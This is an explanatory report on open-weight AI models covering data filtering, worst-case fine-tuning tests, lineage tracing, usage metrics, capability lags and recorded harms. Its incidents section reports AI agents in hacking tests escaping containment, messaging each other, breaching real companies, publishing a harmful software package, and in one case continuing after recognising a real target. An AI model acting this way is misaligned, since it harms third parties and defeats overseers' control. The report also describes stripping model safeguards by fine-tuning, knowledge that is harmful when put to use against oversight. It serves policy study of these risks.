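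O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who could do that much could probably do more. They think expert data would be harder to obtain, since the documents and test questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000. Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information.

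The experiment used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size. Filtering also seems to work better on specialised knowledge than on general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. It would probably not help with the discharge summaries, because a developer could not remove a habit of leaving out one of two similar medicines by deleting a subject from the training data.

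### Testing what a model could become

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can also try to find out what an attacker could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking, and kept them all private.

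The first version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats.

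The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1-0528 with a browser. Training on 264 hacking exercises made little difference to its hacking ability. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints, and many of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

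According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used the results to judge whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that OpenAI's own altered versions had not reached "High". Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI thought the additional risk was small.

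In these tests OpenAI judged its own model, although it did involve an outside organisation. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also say they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. The results reflect the techniques available in August 2025, and attackers can apply newer ones to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

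Comparing each release with existing open models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than 4 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. Five releases in a row could each pass and together raise the top open-model score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering total risk as well. Ranking developers by the risk each release adds would give all five releases low scores.

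### Why the filtering results differ

Wallace and colleagues also studied the effect of reducing biology data in training. OpenAI had filtered dangerous content out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. After the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini too, the two models performed similarly on biology tests, so the cut seemed to have no substantial effect.

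This doesn't directly contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter flagged and compared models that were otherwise very similar, whereas OpenAI halved some of the data and compared two products that may have differed in other ways. Half of the documents may be enough for a large model to learn the subject. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, suggest that the details of filtering matter a great deal. They add that developers disclose too little about their filters for an exact comparison.

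*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) supports strict filtering, though only in fairly small models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at handling those proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect grew with size across models from 35 million to 3 billion parameters. If that pattern holds for large language models, filtering might become more useful as they grow, but the study did not test that.

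Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed a subject during training as well as filtering it out, using medical knowledge as their example. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training text to match an unfiltered model on medical research papers as one trained with filtering alone.

Removing a subject from the training data would hinder a software firm adapting the model for a hospital as much as an attacker, so a developer has to choose subjects that few legitimate users will need. Removing whole documents can also remove useful material, because undesirable passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore proposes filtering individual tokens.

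### How flaws pass to descendants

A descendant starts as a copy of its base model's weights. Fine-tuning adjusts them, often using a narrow set of examples, and may barely affect behaviour that the examples don't cover. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin layer on top. This may help explain why a model can easily lose its refusals but keep older flaws. Developers usually teach refusals late in training, whereas a flaw may come from the much longer training before that.

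Bengio and colleagues note that firms building on an open model inherit its weaknesses, such as vulnerability to particular attacks. Those firms may not know that their products are related.

The developer can correct the medicine error in a new base model, but this would not change the software firm's fine-tuned version. To pass on the fix, the firm would have to notice the new release, download it, repeat the training on clinical notes and test the result. The host would then have to install the new version, and the hospital might want to run its own checks before using it.

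Suppose that 70% of software firms adopt the correction, that hosts install 80% of the resulting updates, and that hospitals accept 90% of those. Only about half of the hospitals would get the fix:

$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50$$

These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows how quickly a correction can be lost even when most organisations act responsibly.

### Why the losses don't return to the developer

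When investors stopped funding Citigroup's investment vehicles, the bank rescued them, and their assets returned to its balance sheet. A downloaded model needs no further funding, so a funding crisis would not return it to its developer. The developer could publish a corrected model, warn users or compensate victims, but it would not regain control over the copies. Its revenue might not change, because the hospital was never its customer.

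Legal liability could make the developer bear some of the loss. A patient harmed by a faulty discharge summary would probably claim against the hospital first, and the hospital might then seek compensation from the software firm. To claim against the developer, someone would need to show that the fault came from the base model and not from the firm's own training. The firm's only contract with the developer may be a licence, and open licences often disclaim responsibility for defects. Casper and colleagues note that open models may be modified many times, often in different countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable.

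Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both treat responsibility for altered open models as unsettled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly settles who has regulatory duties. As Tse and colleagues describe it, a firm that modifies a model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning on clinical notes probably wouldn't meet that threshold, and provider status doesn't determine who has to compensate a patient. Liability is likely to work best when investigators can trace an unmodified model's defect to a developer that courts can reach. Even then, the developer may not pay until years after the harm, whereas Citigroup took on its investment vehicles within months.

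Concern for its reputation may influence a developer sooner, even before it releases anything. Bengio and colleagues include reputation among the pressures that encourage leading companies to deploy models safely, although they also find that developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. OpenAI would have faced severe criticism if an attacker had easily turned gpt-oss into a weapons adviser, which may be one reason it tested for that. A subtle error in a renamed descendant is much less likely to damage the original developer's reputation, because a hospital using the descendant may not know which base model it came from. A small developer with little reputation to protect may feel hardly any pressure, even if many other firms have built on its model.

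## How far and how fast do open models spread, and can their use be counted?

Nobody keeps a register of who runs an open model, so researchers estimate its spread from data on public websites. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models and other people upload altered versions. The site counts downloads, and people who upload an altered version can record which model they started from. Researchers also use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and logs how much text each one processes.

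### Who gets the downloads

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's own logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the site's downloads.

These figures cover every kind of model, including image generators and small programs that sort text into categories. Downloaded models had a mean size of 20.8 billion parameters in 2025, but a median of 406 million. Many downloads are therefore of models unlike the general-purpose base models a ranking would target.

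Until late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell as hobbyists and online communities published their own models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from individuals without a declared organisation received 33.8% of downloads and those from international or online groups 23.8%. Models from Chinese organisations received 17.1%, ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, accounted for 14% between them.

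Longpre and colleagues summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is each developer's share of downloads. Four developers with equal shares would give an index of 0.25, and if one had 70% and the others had 10% each, it would be 0.52. Concentration fell sharply after 2022 and began rising again in 2025.

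Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026, counting any request to Hugging Face for a model's files as a download. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, about 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only in late July 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama models.

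The Chinese share is 17% in one study and 56% in the other mainly because the researchers counted different things. Longpre and colleagues included all types of model and, in their leaderboard, separately listed groups that convert other people's models into formats that run more easily on ordinary computers. Three of these groups received over 22% of recent downloads. If one of them converts a Qwen model, downloads of that version count as "international or online" instead of Chinese. For some other charts, Longpre and colleagues traced such downloads back to the base model, which is closer to what a ranking by lineage would need.

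Small models also dominate the totals. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about three quarters of downloads. They propose a Relative Adoption Metric that compares each model with others of similar size:

$$RAM(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

A model's score is $D/C_{10}$, where $D$ is the number of downloads model $m$ has received $t$ days after release and $C_{10}$ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among leading models in size group $b$. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, when $C_{10}$ for its group was about 500,000, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. The metric is good at identifying large models that have become unusually popular. It does not measure total reach, because a model can score highly in a group that few people download.

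### Counting descendants

On Hugging Face, people who upload a fine-tuned model can name its parent in a tag. Lambert and Brand used these tags to count the descendants of the models they tracked. They left out uploads with five or fewer downloads and files that were only conversions of a model for use on personal computers.

Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new descendants in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026, when Qwen had 69%. The most popular base for new work changed twice in just over two years. The tags can also be abused. Lambert and Brand attribute an unusual spike in June 2024 mostly to spam their filter missed.

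*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the same kind of tag to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One IBM model, granite-3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as compressed copies that stored the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep, so a hospital could be using a model many steps removed from the one whose flaw it inherited.

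The trees show only relationships that somebody declared. If the software firm in the discharge-summary example never uploaded its fine-tuned model, that model would not appear. The method also treats two sizes of the same product, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, as separate families because neither descends from the other, although they may share training data and therefore flaws. Merged models have more than one parent, so a regulator would have to decide whether to credit each parent in full, divide the credit or choose one parent.

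Documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes a model, was on average about twice as long as its child's. The licence changed in about 15% of the parent-child pairs, sometimes to one that dropped the parent's conditions. If uploaders are careless about licences, which can have legal consequences, a regulator should not expect them to be much more careful about recording parentage.

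Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to check the origins and other features of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. This is a practical way to check the models that matter most to a ranking, but it would be expensive for hundreds of thousands of models and depends on published evidence.

### Testing for a hidden parent

If nobody has declared which model another was built from, an investigator can compare its weights with those of the suspected parent. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy, so light training leaves most of its weights close to the original's. Models trained separately from different random starting values would not match like this. If the suspected descendant is available only through an API, the investigator can send both models the same unusual questions and see whether they make the same odd mistakes. That evidence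 is weaker, since models trained on similar text may give similar answers without being related.

Long further training moves a model's weights away from the original's, and merging blends them with another model's. Someone hiding a model's origin could also rearrange its internal units without changing its answers, which would defeat a number-by-number comparison of weights. A developer can also train a new model on another model's answers (distillation), and the new model may then share some of the old one's behaviour without containing any of its weights. Casper and colleagues include tracing models' origins among the open technical problems in managing open weights.

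Even an accurate test would produce many false matches across a site as large as Hugging Face. Suppose that 20,000 of a million models descend from a particular base, and that a test finds 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

$$\text{true matches} = 0.95 \times 20{,}000 = 19{,}000$$

$$\text{false matches} = 0.01 \times 980{,}000 = 9{,}800$$

About a third of the flagged models would be unrelated to the base. These error rates are invented, but any regulator that searched the whole site would face the same problem. A test is more useful when an investigator already suspects a particular parent model, for example after several hospitals report the same medicine error.

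### Why a download is not a use

A download shows that a computer requested a file. Many of these requests come from software projects that test their code automatically. Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M during its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Limiting each user to one download a day removes some repeats, but a daily test would still add 365 downloads a year.

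Old software keeps downloading models from before 2023, so Longpre and colleagues often counted downloads only in a model's first year. They also argue that a better version of most models appears within a year. But this method leaves out, for example, a hospital system that keeps downloading a reliable two-year-old model.

Hugging Face's download counts barely reflect other kinds of use. A hospital group could download a model once, install it at 50 sites and use it for years, and a cloud company could keep its own copy for thousands of customers. The counts also exclude downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope. An idle test model could therefore have hundreds of times as many recorded downloads as a model that writes letters for patients every day.

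Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these problems but think the broad trends still hold, because the other usage data they examined correlate strongly with downloads. Longpre and colleagues also recommend download figures for studying trends and relative popularity, but caution against treating them as precise measures of concentration.

### What people actually run

OpenRouter's logs are closer to a measure of use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service, mainly between November 2024 and November 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

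Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter grew to about a third by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13% over the year, ranging from 1.2% in one early week to nearly 30% in some later weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues consider the platform representative of wider use. Longpre and colleagues disagree, because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and models and its figures overrepresent models that customers cannot easily reach through another API. The data also leave out models that organisations run on their own computers and much of the use by large companies.

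Developers rank differently by cumulative downloads than by token totals. The downloads in the table come from Lambert and Brand, and the token totals from Aubakirova and colleagues.

| Model family | Hugging Face downloads | OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942.1 million (to March 2026) | 5.59 trillion |
| Llama | 476.0 million (to March 2026) | 3.96 trillion |
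| DeepSeek | 128.2 million (to January 2026) | 14.37 trillion |
| Mistral | 124.3 million (to January 2026) | 2.92 trillion |
| OpenAI's open models | 79.0 million (since July 2025) | 1.65 trillion |

Qwen had several times as many downloads as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's models processed more than twice as many tokens. The difference in dates is too small to explain this. Qwen publishes many small models that people can run themselves, whereas DeepSeek is strongest among models with more than 250 billion parameters. Few people have computers that can run models that large, so users tend to pay a host, which may download the model once and serve it to many customers.

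Token counts don't measure how important a use is. More than half of the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter went to role-play and storytelling. A thousand tokens of fiction count the same as a thousand tokens of hospital discharge summaries, though a mistake in a summary could do far more harm.

Use also shifts quickly. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August, though their data covered only each month's ten leading models, so some people were probably still using Meta's Llama models. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January 2026. Cumulative downloads hide such changes because they can never fall. Llama was still second in the download table long after it had left the top ten on OpenRouter.

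### How soon open models catch up

A ranking also has to deal with abilities that spread from one developer to another. A developer may be the only one with a model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, until another developer publishes an open model that can do the same. Researchers estimate this delay by asking how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open one:

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

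An open model's lag can be measured as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test and the open model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to an index that combines several difficult tests. In June 2026, Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60, and open models might need much more or less than 3.4 months to match that score.

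Measuring the lag on the day of an open release also tends to understate it. Suppose a closed model scored 52 three months before GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 scored lower, so if an open model took another three months to reach 52, the delay for that level of ability would be six months.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to estimate that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models were not clearly catching up.

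The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking ability separately in July 2026. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests included individual hacking tasks and simulated computer networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The testers did not tune their methods to get the best results from each open model, which may have made the gap look slightly longer than it was.

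Newer results do not show the gap continuing to close. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

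The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Developers can train on public tests, or on questions like them, which may inflate their models' scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results from public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. However, the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which run them badly.

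### What the lag means for an annual list

Suppose a regulator publishes its list every January, and new abilities appear in closed models at a steady rate during the year. With a lag of $L$ months, the share that reaches open weights before the next list is:

$$\frac{12 - L}{12}$$

With a four-month lag, two thirds of the year's new abilities would be public before the next list came out, and with a seven-month lag, about 42% would be. An ability that only one ranked firm had in January could be available to anyone between May and August.

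The regulator could still require the ranked firm to check its customers and watch for cyberattacks. But by the summer, an attacker could avoid those checks by downloading another developer's model, and that developer might not be on the list. The firm's ranking would still be useful for other purposes, such as planning for the loss of its service.

Xiaomi's share of tokens went from zero to a quarter in a month, which is unlikely to happen with a bank's share of cross-border lending. A yearly list of open models would therefore need a way to add a model between editions. A regulator could review the figures every quarter and assess a new open model as soon as it appeared if it matched the abilities of a ranked closed one.

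### Measures that could support a ranking today

Downloads are the best starting point because Hugging Face records them the same way for every model. A regulator could count each user once a day, use only the last twelve months of data, and credit repackaged models and declared fine-tunes to their base model. Each lineage would then have a share of the total, as each bank does in the bank score.

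The shares would still be rough, because Lambert and Brand give two totals for the language models they tracked, 2.04 billion downloads and "over 3 billion", without reconciling them. If downloads were the only indicator in a bank-style score, Qwen would score about 4,600 with the smaller total and no more than about 3,100 with the larger one, both far above the bank cut-off of 130. Nvidia's models, including Nemotron, had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, which would score about 150 with the smaller total and about 100 with the larger one. Whether Nvidia made the list would therefore depend on which total the regulator chose.

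Token counts from hosts could correct some of the errors in download counts, especially for large models such as DeepSeek's. OpenRouter's data cover only one service, so for now they are better suited to flagging models that downloads underrate than to setting scores. Counts of descendants could also help, because they show which base models other developers choose to build on. The family trees would help a regulator work out whom to warn about a flaw.

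A regulator could use this evidence to defend a short list of the most widely used open lineages, grouped in broad tiers without exact scores. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek would qualify whether use is measured by downloads or by tokens. Further down the list, the order would depend too much on the counting method to justify different obligations for neighbouring models.

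## Where have harms involving AI models arisen so far?

Records of actual harm are a more direct guide to where risk concentrates than download and token counts, which measure how widely people use a model and may not reflect how much harm it does. But the records have to identify who controlled the model at the time, which could be the developer, a contractor testing the model, a customer of the developer's service, a deployer, or someone with an altered copy of an open model.

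### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it can break into computers. In a common exercise, the model must find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a simulated network. Developers usually run these tests without the filters and monitoring they add for the public, to find out what the model itself can do. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), omitting these safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

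In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, meaning models that take many steps without supervision, escaped from a test the company was running on its own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched outside services for answers to tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

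OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face. They obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. They also entered a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and parts of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. In May, the company's agents also broke into RubyGems, a community-run service that distributes software, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked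 three companies*.

OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. The company limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For May and June, outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account.

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have used the research model, so a ranking based on reach would have put it near the bottom. The July incident supports Mehta's decision to set a minimum reach score for capable models.

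### A fault at a shared contractor

Four developers, including OpenAI, ran tests with Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses models' hacking abilities. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the computers were online by mistake, so models looking for a fictional target found real organisations.

| Developer | Who ran the test | What the models reached | Who disclosed it |
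|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, an application on Modal and OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Anthropic with Irregular | Three organisations from April onwards, and other outside systems in January | Anthropic on 30 July; the January case in September |
| OpenAI | OpenAI with Irregular | A real website with the same name as the fictional target | OpenAI on 4 August |
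| Meta | Irregular | One outside service | Meta on 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | Three companies, in May | Google on 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and the review uncovered Anthropic's first three incidents. Six runs, about one in 23,500, reached real systems. The most serious incident involved attacks on one company in four runs, which reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a harmful package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and the model then got further into that company's infrastructure. Anthropic could contact only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

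Meta did not identify its model or the affected company. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the company's internal systems. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Irregular case was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

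Google had been one of the last large developers without a public security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In late July, Irregular told Google that its Gemini model had breached three external organisations. Google thought the breaches did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped each time once it identified the target as real. Google said it had informed the three organisations and the federal authorities, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

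Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the incidents show more about how developers manage their suppliers than about what the models can do. She dates them all to May, but Anthropic's began in January, so the fault may have lasted several months.

Her conclusion explains how the models got online, but not how far they went afterwards. In all four runs against the same company, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered but wrongly dismissed the possibility that it was on the real internet. A newer research model stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as mainly an operational failure, and cautions that three isolated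 cases are not a controlled comparison of the models.

A single fault in Irregular's testing arrangements affected four of the largest AI developers. Irregular would not appear on a list of important developers, because it doesn't develop general-purpose models. Investigators would count this fault four times if they counted incidents by developer, and once if they counted by cause.

### Customers of closed models

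In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for the most important decisions. It investigated, banned the accounts and notified the victims.

Anthropic could do this because the attackers' requests passed through its service, leaving records that helped to end the campaign after its safeguards had failed to prevent it. If the group had run an equally capable open model on its own computers, the victims might still have detected the intrusion, but there would have been no account to ban. Outsiders can do little to check the 80–90% figure because Anthropic holds the logs.

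Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that uses an AI service while it runs to write code that helps it avoid detection. The provider can disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account. Malware that carried its own model would not have this weakness, but in early 2026 suitable models were still too large. Open models that run well on ordinary computers could eventually remove that obstacle.

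Control by the developer can also fail when unauthorised users gain access to a restricted model, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Models can harm people even without being misused, as when OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o encouraged self-harm. Bengio and colleagues mention people who took their own lives after long conversations with chatbots, though investigations into those cases were continuing. A developer that runs its own chatbot is also its deployer.

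### Altered open models

The strongest evidence of harm from open models concerns sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. They cite, among other sources, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online. In 2023, the charity's analysts examined a single dark-web forum and reported nearly 3,000 AI-made images that broke British law.

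Several people may contribute to one of these images. A developer publishes a general image generator, someone else trains it further on sexual or abusive material, and an offender runs the result on a private computer. The developer has no control when the crime happens, but it chose the original model's training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2023 study which showed that an open dataset behind Stable Diffusion and other well-known image generators contained hundreds of child sexual abuse images. They add that removing sexual content from training data is emerging as an effective way to make intimate images of real people harder to produce.

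Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, the model families with the strongest case for inclusion on a list of widely used open models, are mainly language models. A ranking built on language-model data would leave out the image generators involved in the best-documented harm. To cover them, a regulator would need a separate list or an indicator that gives more weight to serious uses.

For text models, Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned "thousands" of open models specifically to disable safeguards, though they give no exact count. Uploaders often advertise the change in a model's name or description, which helps researchers find such models, but nobody can count the ones that people keep private. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples undid one type of safeguard, attempts to make a model forget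 harmful knowledge.

The number of altered models indicates how easily people can get one, but it is a poor measure of harm. Some people want a model without refusals for fiction or security research, and many uploads may have hardly any users, though a single altered model could serve thousands of criminals. Casper and colleagues also cite research on variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but finding one online does not establish that anyone used it to attack a victim. To confirm that, investigators would usually need the attacker's computer or records from whoever ran the model.

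### Harms at deployers

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada was clearly the deployer, but it didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case doesn't help trace the fault to a base model.

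Incident databases can also miss the organisation that trained the base model. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, mostly from the news, and lists the alleged deployer, the alleged developer and the people harmed. A researcher could use those entries to calculate how often each party was involved. But if a faulty discharge summary reached the news, the entry would probably list the hospital as the deployer and the software firm as the developer, and might not mention the base model's developer.

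The shares would also depend on how the researcher counted incidents with more than one responsible party. Suppose 100 entries all list a deployer and 60 of them also list a separate developer. Deployers would appear in 100% of incidents and developers in 60%, but deployers would account for 62.5% of the 160 mentions and developers for 37.5%. Neither calculation shows who could have prevented the harm.

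The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from news articles and sorts them partly by what the AI system did. Bengio and colleagues use it to show that monthly reports involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. Their chart does not break the reports down by who was responsible. The increase may reflect more press interest in AI as well as more harm.

Some deployers intend the harm. Most "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, explicitly target women, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. Schools have reported pupils using these apps on their classmates. The apps' operators chose and advertised this purpose, so they are obvious parties to regulate, whether they run an open model or buy access to a closed one.

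### Who can see misuse

After its first review, Anthropic searched far more widely. The Next Web reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer examination. This search uncovered the January incident only in August. Few developers would have the resources for such a search, and a company that published its weights could not search other people's use of the model at all.

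Even companies with good records may not disclose everything. Researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web. Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents would reduce this reporting bias, but The Next Web points out that companies would have to report an incident only once they know what happened.

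Suppose that criminals misuse closed models 100 times and open models 100 times in a year. Providers detect and disclose 40% of the closed cases, while investigators trace only 5% of the open ones. The closed models' share of recorded misuse would be:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.40}{100 \times 0.40 + 100 \times 0.05} = \frac{40}{45} \approx 89\%$$

The true share is half. These rates are invented, but a similar difference in detection could make a careful provider look like the main source of a problem it shares equally with others. A ranking that added points for every disclosed incident would also give companies a reason to stop looking for incidents.

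News coverage adds another bias, because journalists are more likely to report an error by a famous company's chatbot than the same error by an unfamiliar product. When they do cover the unfamiliar product, they may name the app but not the model behind it.

The evidence about open models is much better for abuse imagery than for fraud or hacking. One reason may be that offenders share the images, so analysts can find them without help from whoever ran the model, and charities and police forces search for them.

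Surveys of victims also don't rely on companies. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (about 350) said someone had created intimate images of them without consent. Victims usually can't know which model the perpetrator used, so such surveys are better at measuring the harm than at identifying its source. They may still undercount the harm, since some victims are reluctant to come forward.

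### What did the open model add?

The use of an open model in a crime does not show whether the model's release made the crime more likely, because the offender might otherwise have used a closed model, ordinary software or another open model. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already create. OpenAI applied this idea when it compared gpt-oss with other open models on biology tests.

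The marginal risk of open image generators appears substantial for abuse imagery. Offenders already had photo-editing software, and some could have tried to get past the filters on closed services. If modified open models became the most common tools anyway, they probably offered something the alternatives lacked, such as freedom from filters and account checks. The 2025 spying campaign is harder to classify. The attackers used a closed model, so they might not have needed an equally capable open one to begin the attack, but it could have let them continue after Anthropic banned their accounts.

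Critics reply that this comparison is backward-looking. Bengio and colleagues worry, as OpenAI's researchers did about gpt-oss, that small increases can add up over successive releases.

The alternatives to an open model can also disappear. Suppose a developer publishes a model because a closed competitor already gives similar help with hacking. A month later, the competitor adds better filters and starts checking its customers' identities. The open model is now the easier option, and its developer can't withdraw the copies. The original comparison, accurate at release, is now misleading.

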